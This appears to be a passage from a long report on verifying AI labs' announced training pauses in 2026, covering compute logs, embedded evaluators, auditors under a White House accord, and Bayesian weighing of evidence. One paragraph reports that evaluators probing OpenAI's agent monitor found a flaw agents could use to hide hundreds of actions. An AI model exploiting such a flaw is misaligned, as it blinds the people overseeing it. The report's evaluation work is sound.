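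Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would instead record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Their device would store hashes of the traffic, and an auditor could later ask the lab to produce the data behind any of them. The chance of catching a false record is:

1 − (1 − m)^k

where m is the share of records that are false and k is the number the auditor checks. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 100,000 is false, the auditor needs about 320,000 checks for the same confidence. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it is still a design.

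Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that methods relying on chips and sensors could probably be evaded until researchers made substantial progress. Tests since then have mostly used single chips, small models or simulations. But many researchers in this field assume a government determined to cheat. A lab that wants people to believe it has paused can open its logs, so it has less need to wait for new hardware.

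### Which halts compute evidence can establish

| Halt | From outside | With inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Release hold | Nothing useful | Logs can show whether the model is serving customers |
| Run delay | Sometimes whether the planned site was ready | Strong evidence that a giant run has not started |
| Training pause | At most, a drop in heat if whole sites go idle | Strong for pretraining; for RL, inspectors must also know which model each job trains |
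| Research pause | Nothing useful unless the lab shuts whole sites | An upper limit on how much research continues |
| Waiting period | Nothing useful | Logs can show which model each research job used |

A postponed giant training run is the easiest case to check. To verify Anthropic's delay, an inspector would need a list of the company's largest jobs since early November and enough meter readings or invoices to show that the list was complete. These records would show whether the run had started early, but not whether Anthropic could have started it in November.

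For OpenAI's September halt, the scheduler log should show when each interrupted job stopped and whether it restarted on 1 October. It might also show whether pretraining continued during the halt, if an inspector could link each large job to a model and a stage of training.

A halt to small experiments is the hardest to verify, because they resemble permitted work and use very little compute. Scher reports that about half of the improvements in Barnett's study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Even if an inspector could account for 99.5% of the chip-hours in the example fleet, the remaining 0.5% would be equivalent to about 7,000 chips, enough to run nearly 900 eight-chip experiments at once.

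However, the larger tests that researchers need to confirm their ideas are easier to notice. Close accounting of compute use could therefore stop a lab from confirming many of its ideas during a pause, even if it couldn't stop researchers from coming up with them.

A lab could make a research pause much easier to check by using its research chips to serve customers instead. Customers' bills would then account for much of the computing, and a monitor like Kimpson's would only have to learn a limited range of normal work. The lab would also have to open the logs of its employees' use of its models, because an agent designing an experiment for a researcher looks much like one writing software for a customer.

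## Using evaluators and auditors inside the lab

Job logs, training schedules and readiness reviews would settle most questions about a pause, but they stay inside the company, so an outsider has to go in to read them. An embedded evaluator works in the lab's offices with access close to an employee's. Outside researchers worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, sometimes during a halt, but they were there to study other things.

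### What an embedded evaluator can check

An evaluator can compare the schedules from before and after a decision to pause, and use the readiness reviews to work out how much of the delay was voluntary. For Anthropic's postponed run, the most useful documents would date from October.

An evaluator can also see who got the chips freed by the pause and whether the affected teams' written goals changed. Exceptions to the pause are almost invisible from outside, but an evaluator can ask for every request to continue a project, including those that managers refused. If managers refused none, the pause probably didn't constrain anyone. The evaluator can also check whether the lab had its evidence of safety before it decided to resume or wrote it up afterwards.

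The access an evaluator needs depends on what the lab says it has stopped.

| Halt | Records needed | When the evaluator has to be there |
|---|---|---|
| Release hold | The launch plan with its original date; records of who is using the model | Briefly, at any time |
| Run delay | Old and new training schedules; readiness reviews; a list of the largest jobs | Any time if the lab kept the old schedules, and again when the run starts |
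| Training pause | The records for a run delay, plus the model and training stage behind each large job, and all exceptions | During the halt and at the restart |
| Research pause | The records for a training pause, plus code from a sample of small jobs, agents' activity logs, team goals and outside contracts | Throughout, with private interviews |
| Waiting period | The date each model finished training; which model each research agent used | After every new model |

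Only a research pause would require evaluators to read much code that reveals how the lab designs its models. They could verify the other halts mostly from dates and job records.

Regular access also matters. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has done most of the outside reviews at frontier labs. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than assessments of one model at its release. The case for periodic assessments is especially strong for pauses, since a lab can start and finish a pause between two releases.

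### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most detailed outside study yet of how fast a lab is improving its models. METR had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and used internal surveys, data on AI use and about 15 staff interviews to judge how much AI had contributed.

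Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, also with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster.

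The estimate has known weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers can't examine most of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative in its roughly 100-page report. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

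The same method could confirm a long slowdown but not the halts of 2026. Suppose Anthropic had stopped all capabilities research for six weeks of the past year and otherwise worked at the same speed. Its rate of improvement would have been:

1.9 × 46/52 ≈ 1.7 times the earlier rate

That is well inside METR's confidence interval. A complete stop would have to last roughly 11 weeks before the estimate fell below 1.5. If the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic's postponed run delays progress by two to three days, the index cannot show the delay.

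The choice of baseline is another problem. A lab that doubles its 2025 pace and then halves it is back at its 2025 pace, so a comparison with 2025 would not reveal the slowdown. The index can also only be calculated for finished models, and the model from the postponed run won't exist until well into 2027.

The other data METR received would be much more useful. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary, which lists training compute in several areas, spending on AI agents over time, code output for some research teams, and researcher headcount. If the lab supplied these by day or week, an evaluator could look for a drop when a halt began and a recovery when it ended. METR also saw forecasts of a future model's results. A forecast the lab made before deciding to pause would be a good baseline, because nobody would have had a reason to adjust it.

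METR's report also contains a small piece of evidence about Anthropic's summer halt. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October. Finishing models this steadily fits Anthropic's description of a halt in higher-risk RL environments better than Fortune's description of a broader halt. But the dates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of a few weeks.

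Anthropic let METR publish those dates even though it redacted much else. It could presumably also let an evaluator publish the month in which a postponed run was due to start.

### Reviews at OpenAI

OpenAI had outside researchers in its offices for most of its two-week halt in RL training, which probably began on 20 July. The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one person from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and their work devices stayed in the building.

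Their task was to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, as it existed up to 21 July. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. During a research pause, an evaluator would probably rely on similar logs to check that agents had stopped doing capabilities work. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

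The METR and Redwood review can't support OpenAI's account of the restart, because the researchers had left almost six weeks before the September halt began. METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced that it had resumed training. The Straits Times covered both in one article, so a reader could easily take the review as support for that account.

METR also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Two of its employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on 7 to 13 July, a week before OpenAI shut down its RL training.

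No third party has publicly confirmed any of the 2026 halts, as far as the published reviews and press coverage show. METR's *Updates*, which lists its publications up to 5 November, includes reviews of risk reports, monitoring systems and incidents, but none of a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked METR to examine the incidents that led to their summer halts. Neither is reported to have asked it to check that training had stopped, which would have been a much smaller job.

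### Anthropic's embedded evaluators and OpenAI's promise

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, their access is roughly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. This team is separate from the METR staff who studied acceleration.

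The six arrived more than two weeks before November, when Anthropic says it had planned to begin its next pretraining run, and more than six weeks before Amodei announced the delay. If the run was still scheduled for November in mid-October, they may have been able to see that. They are probably the best-placed outsiders to say whether Anthropic really had planned to start then.

It is unclear whether anyone has asked the evaluators to check a pause, and press accounts of the terms don't mention it. METR may publish findings on risks, incidents and practices, and a delay that Anthropic adopted for safety could reasonably count as a practice. But access equal to a risk team's may not include cluster reservations or readiness reviews, which a risk team doesn't necessarily need. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators' access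 to extend to training, which is encouraging but not specific.

Amodei proposed in November that the law should require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. In the passage quoted by Lifland, their duties would include verifying that safety practices "operate as described". That wording would cover Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Companies would also have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model, which would leave a record of when each run started. Neither proposal would establish when a postponed run had been due to start, unless the evaluators also kept old schedules.

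OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, but as of mid-October it had not presented a plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Its summer pilot with METR and Redwood gave real access, but only to two people for three weeks.

### The White House Accord's auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI) will bring in more outsiders. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. The two-page document creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

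The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, an internal team to see that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board to receive the reports. The White House added dates on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. Each company is to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

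The Accord doesn't ask auditors to check whether a company has paused. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls concern what models can do and whether they break into systems, not how fast a company develops them, so an auditor could conclude that every control worked without looking at the company's training schedules.

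OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is a control, so an auditor could test it and might find out why it seems to have failed on 20 September. That would verify an emergency stop, but the auditor would have no instruction to check whether the wider halt that followed was complete.

The companies could close this gap themselves by adding announced halts to the minimum standards due in January. The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it leaves the companies to develop standards together. Anthropic should also have its auditor in place by the time it decides whether to start the postponed run, and could ask the auditor to review that decision.

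### How independent the evaluators are

METR does not accept payment from the companies for its evaluations. Donors fund it, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August. METR says on its website that the companies do give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It could pay for the tokens itself, but it relies on the labs for access, and a lab that disliked a report could decline to invite it back.

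Other evaluators have closer ties. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. According to Clubic, Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include having no stake in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Faculty does not appear to meet that standard. Under the Accord, too, each company hires its own auditor, which critics compare to the conflicts of interest in accounting.

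The right to publish varies much more than the funding does.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish | May it disclose redactions? | Do the reported terms mention a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | A broad summary; OpenAI kept the 61-page report and could redact sensitive information | No | No |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | Its conclusions; Anthropic could redact any non-public evidence | Yes | No |
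| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Its findings, minus narrow categories of information | Yes, and it may dispute them publicly | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, reviewing biological and chemical risks | Only what Anthropic approves | Unclear | No |
| Auditors under the Accord | Not specified; they report to the board committee | Not specified | No |

The embedded team has the best terms on this list. Its right to dispute a redaction would be especially useful for checking a pause. For example, METR could report that Anthropic had removed the original start date of a training run, and that the date had changed METR's view of the delay. Readers would then know that the redaction mattered, even without seeing the date.

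METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company's reliance on a staff survey. In November, METR found that the public version of the August report understated how much research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. These public criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than any contract. Anthropic let METR into its offices in October, after the first criticism.

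But METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an agency that can fine the bank or restrict its business. If METR concluded that Anthropic had restarted too early, it could tell the public, but nothing in the reported terms would require the company to stop again.

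### Why labs want secrecy, and what evaluators could publish anyway

The labs keep so much back for two main reasons. Evaluators may work with several rival companies, and the labs worry that they will carry commercial secrets from one to another. Anthropic has responded by keeping the embedded team's work from METR staff on METR's other projects. The labs also have some reason to worry about theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

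The second reason is safety. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the acceleration report. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

That is a good argument for hiding research methods but a poor one for hiding the facts about a pause, since a rival learns little about how to train a model from knowing when another lab paused training. The dates do reveal something about when the lab's next product will arrive, but a lab that has announced a delay has already disclosed most of that.

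Redactions also need not be as extensive as November's. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR said that, except where noted, none of them had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. But the report covered the risk from agents working inside the companies, which is less commercially sensitive than the causes of faster research. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena the full, unredacted acceleration report.

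Some critics think the labs admit too few evaluators for the access to mean much. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, or nearly 900 for each embedded evaluator. His objection is probably right for a research pause, because the evaluators would have to follow thousands of small jobs. But two people with the right records could check a run delay in a few days.

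Adler's call for "predictable, verifiable pacing" suggests what they should report. He also told Nolan that companies needed to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, so a useful report would cover both the dates and the safety work. Before a halt begins, or soon afterwards, the lab and the evaluator could agree on a few facts that the lab may not redact:

- the planned date before the decision, and whether the lab could have met it
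- the dates on which the work stopped and restarted
- the number of exceptions, with a general description of each
- whether the lab met its stated condition before it resumed
- which records the evaluator asked for and did not get

Anthropic could ask METR to report on these points before pretraining starts in January. The evaluators are already in the building, and the records from October should still exist.

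## Reaching a verdict from mixed evidence

No outside evaluator has yet confirmed any of the 2026 halts. Anyone judging one has to combine company statements, staff changes and scraps of other evidence, most of which come from the lab itself. A procedure with four steps makes it harder to go wrong:

1. Write down the exact claim: which lab, which work, from when to when, and what the lab had planned to do instead.
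2. List what one would expect to see if the claim were true and if it were false. Drop anything that would look the same either way.
3. Weigh each remaining item by how much more likely it is in one case than in the other. Count evidence from a single source only once.
4. Give separate verdicts for a release hold, a run delay, a training pause and a research pause, and date them.

The exact claim matters because wording varies, sometimes within a single article. NDTV carried a Reuters story about Anthropic's IPO filing. According to the headline, the company halted "AI training". According to the opening sentence, it "paused training of its next-generation flagship AI model", and according to the next paragraph, which follows the filing most closely, it delayed pretraining a new base model. Someone who checked the headline's claim of a training pause, when the filing described a run delay,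 would soon find Anthropic training other models and might wrongly conclude that the company had lied.

Four verdicts are enough. "Confirmed" means someone outside the lab has seen records the lab could not easily have altered. "Probable" means the evidence favours the claim but comes mainly from the lab. "Unsupported" means there is no real evidence for the claim, and "contradicted" means there is good evidence against it.

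### Benchmark scores

An obvious check is whether a lab's models improved more slowly after a pause. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the natural measure. Its scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch AI fixed the scores of two models (130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5) and measures all others against them, so a score is informative only in comparison with another. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If all progress stopped for six weeks, the loss would be:

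14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points

If a lab postponed one run for six weeks but kept progressing at 95% of its normal speed, roughly what the AI Futures estimate implies, it would lose a twentieth of its normal six-week gain, or about 0.1 points.

Neither loss would be visible in the scores. For the record-setting models of spring 2026, Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 3 points either side of the score. If the errors in two models' scores are independent, the difference between them is uncertain by about 4 points either way. A complete standstill would have to last around four months to produce a loss that large. A run delay that kept progress at 95% of its normal speed would have to last about six years, although progress would not stay at 95% for nearly that long.

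Records also arrive in uneven steps. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At the usual rate, five points is more than four months of progress, or about three times the progress that would be lost in a six-week standstill. The steps between earlier records ranged from 0.3 to 6 points.

Old scores on the index can also shift by a few points because, as Globaia notes, Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November 2026. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. That should help, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies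 a remaining weakness: a perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, so the result depends on an assumption. This problem is likely to be worst for the strongest models, which are the ones that matter for judging a pause.

Comparing growth rates instead of single scores doesn't solve the problem. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put growth since the start of 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. That interval is 5 points wide, about the growth a lab would miss if it made no progress during three separate six-week periods.

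Safety measures can lower a model's benchmark scores without slowing research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked flagged prompts that evaluators sent through Anthropic's programming interface. Evaluators could retry those prompts on the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to the older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. A lab that pauses for safety may well tighten its safeguards at the same time, and the resulting dip in its scores could look like slower research.

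Someone judging by the index alone in 2026 would have wrongly concluded that nobody had stopped anything. Between 9 June and 9 November, a period that includes the summer halts at both companies and OpenAI's September halt, the record rose from 162.5 to 174, about twice the usual rate, though the change of method may account for some of the rise. Even if OpenAI had stopped all research for 11 days in September, it would have lost only about 0.4 points.

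### Release dates

Release dates are no better as evidence of a pause. Epoch AI's table lists 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026. The gaps between them ranged from 16 to 104 days and averaged 53. Two of the 12 gaps were at least six weeks longer than average, and both ended by March 2025, before either company had announced a halt in training.

The evidence is hard to interpret partly because the lag between training and release can be long and varies from model to model. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety.

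If the postponed run starts in early January 2027 and takes as long as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4.5, pretraining would end between early April and mid-June. RL, testing and a hold of up to six months would follow, so customers might get the model at any time from summer 2027 to early 2028. That range is too wide for the release date to reveal a six-week shift.

A lab can also release models in a different order and at a different pace than it finished them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 only 12 days later. Fable 5 scored nearly 5 points higher, a gain that normally takes about four months, so Anthropic obviously didn't achieve it between the two releases.

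Release dates are most useful for judging a release hold, since anyone can see that a model is not on sale, but they don't show whether the lab had finished the model.

### A worked case: Anthropic's postponed run

There are two separate claims about Anthropic's November announcement: that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, and that it stopped capabilities research.

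A simple way to weigh the evidence for the move is to use odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Each piece of evidence then changes the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If a lab that had moved a run would publish an essay like Amodei's 40% of the time, and a lab that hadn't would do so 5% of the time, the essay's likelihood ratio would be 8. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so all the numbers in this calculation are illustrative.

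Odds of 1 to 3 are a reasonable starting point. Training runs often slip, so a move is fairly likely. But Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as describing a business built on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, which the company says it must achieve to avoid losing to its rivals. A company with that plan would be reluctant to give up time.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Why |
|---|---|---|
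| Amodei's essay | 8 | It names two months and a minimum length, but Anthropic benefits from looking careful |
| The IPO filing | 2.5 | A false filing carries legal risk, but it comes from the same company and may describe another delay |
| Staff transfers | 1.5 | Anthropic might have moved people to security anyway |
| No employee has disputed the claim | 1.01 | Few people would know, and only five days have passed |
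| Press reports | 1 | Journalists would have reported the essay whether or not it was true |
| New releases, benchmark scores and the share price | 1 | They would look much the same either way |

The ratio of 1.01 comes from the earlier example in which 15 people know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a month. Such a secret has about a 99% chance of lasting five days.

Multiplying the ratios gives about 30, which turns odds of 1 to 3 into odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Different assumptions change this a good deal. Starting at 1 to 9 and giving the essay a ratio of only 4 yields 63%, while starting at even odds and keeping the ratios in the table yields 97%. All three results support the verdict that the move is probable.

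The verdict also depends surprisingly little on whether the filing describes the same delay. Tech Trenches, which treats the two delays as one, quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". If that was an earlier delay, the filing shows only that Anthropic has delayed pretraining before. With a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.5, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

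These figures concern only whether the date moved. If there is a 60% chance that Anthropic could have started in November, the chance that it moved the date and gave up the full six weeks by choice is 0.91 × 0.6, or about 55%. The 60% is close to a pure guess, because outsiders can't see whether the data and the cluster were ready.

The claim that research stopped can be rejected without a calculation, because UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research was continuing. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent this admission, since it makes the delay look less impressive.

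As of 5 December 2026, the verdicts on the announcement are therefore:

- **Release hold:** not applicable, because the model doesn't exist yet.
- **Run delay:** probable, but with an unknown share of the six weeks given up by choice.
- **Training pause:** unsupported. Anthropic announced a delay for one model's pretraining and made no claim to have stopped other training.
- **Research pause:** contradicted by Anthropic's own account.

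### Counting one source several times

Suppose a reader had treated every document as an independent witness, giving the filing the same ratio of 8 as the essay and giving three press reports a ratio of 3 each. The odds would have been:

1/3 × 8 × 8 × 1.5 × 1.01 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 870 to 1

That is a probability of 99.9%. The reader's doubt would have shrunk from about one in 11 to about one in 870, although the extra reports contained no new information about what had happened inside Anthropic.

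Tracing each report back to whoever saw the facts avoids this mistake. The article on WPXI's website is an Associated Press story that also ran on the website of another television station, WSOC. The Associated Press took the dates from Amodei's essay. NDTV's article is a Reuters story, and Reuters took its account of the delay from the filing. Tech Trenches describes the filing and the essay as the same fact presented to two audiences. The three web pages therefore trace back to two wire stories, which relied on two documents from one company.

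A useful test of a report is whether it would have looked different if the claim were false. A summary of the essay would look the same either way. A report would add evidence if the journalist had spoken to an engineer who had seen the November schedule, or had found that the cluster was still waiting for chips. One good independent witness can be stronger evidence than dozens of articles. If METR's embedded evaluators reported that they had seen the November date in October, a likelihood ratio of 20 would be reasonable, and the odds would rise from 10 to 1 to about 200 to 1.

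### False positives and false negatives

In a false positive, an observer mistakes an ordinary delay for a pause. This could happen often even if labs are mostly honest, because ordinary delays are common. Suppose labs plan 20 large runs, and eight are late for ordinary reasons and two because of safety. If the labs describe a quarter of the ordinary delays as caution, they will announce four safety delays, of which only two will be real.

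Companies may be increasingly tempted to present ordinary delays as safety measures. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) imagined in August that a listed OpenAI would have seen a strong market reaction, presumably a fall, to its halt and the cost of its new monitoring. But Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay. Whatever caused the rise, the next company with a late training run has less reason to fear calling the delay a safety measure. An essay like Amodei's should therefore get a lower likelihood ratio next time unless it comes with better evidence.

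A gap in releases can also have a cause outside the lab. In June 2026, soon after Claude Fable 5 came out, the White House used export controls to force it and Claude Mythos 5 offline. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz accurately called this a "pause in the deployment of frontier AI capabilities", but the pause was not voluntary, and the order did not stop Anthropic's research. Someone who later noticed only the weeks-long gap could easily count it as a voluntary release hold.

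A false negative is a real halt that goes unnoticed, as Anthropic's summer halt did until the company disclosed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed seven halts, freezes or delays affecting training in 2026. The public learned of three while they were in force and of three when they were over or mostly over. The timing of the seventh, a delay mentioned in Anthropic's filing, is unclear. There may have been others that neither company has disclosed.

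Silence is therefore weak evidence that a lab is working normally. If labs announce only half of their halts during the halt itself, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 for a halt being under way. A prior probability of 10% would then fall only to about 5%.

Halts can also end without an announcement, so confidence that a halt is continuing should fall as the latest evidence ages. On 21 August, Heath reported that OpenAI's largest RL run was still on hold, and OpenAI has not clearly said since then whether that run has begun. If such a hold had a one-in-five chance of ending each month, the chance that it was still in place on 5 December would be about 46%. The verdict should therefore be "on hold as of 21 August", because the evidence no longer supports an undated "on hold".

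How much certainty an observer should demand depends on what they would do with the verdict. If the odds are 10 to 1 that a claim is true, a rival lab should act on it when the harm from being fooled would be less than ten times the benefit of acting on a true claim. But its response should fit the specific claim that the evidence supports. If the rival stopped its own research because Anthropic had probably moved one run, it would be responding to a much bigger concession than Anthropic had made.

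### What each kind of evidence can show

Some evidence that sounds relevant, such as company-wide spending on computing, is almost useless for detecting any kind of halt. Labs pay for reserved chips even when they don't use them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year, or about 17% every six weeks, so a halt in training would hardly show in the total.

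Embedded evaluators are the most useful single source of evidence. Amodei argued in September that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

The table rates evidence that a halt is real. "Strong" evidence could nearly settle a claim, "some" would noticeably change the odds, and "weak" would barely change them. A lab's admission that work continued is strong evidence against any claim that the work had stopped.

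| Evidence | Release hold | Run delay | Training pause | Research pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company statements and filings | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Press reports based only on those statements | None | None | None | None |
| Staff transfers and job advertisements | None | Weak | Some | Some |
| Several months in which no employee disputes the claim | Weak | Weak | Some | Strong |
| Satellite and thermal images | None | Weak: may show whether the site was ready | Weak, unless whole sites go idle | None, unless whole sites go idle |
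| Job logs, meter readings and invoices | Strong | Strong on whether the run has started; weak on the original date | Strong for pretraining; some for RL | Some: an upper limit on continuing work |
| Embedded evaluators with full records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some: too many small jobs to check them all |
| Release dates | Some: the model is missing, but the reason is unclear | None | None for a short halt | Weak, and only after many months |
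| Benchmark scores | None | None | None for a short halt | Weak, unless the halt lasts about four months or more |
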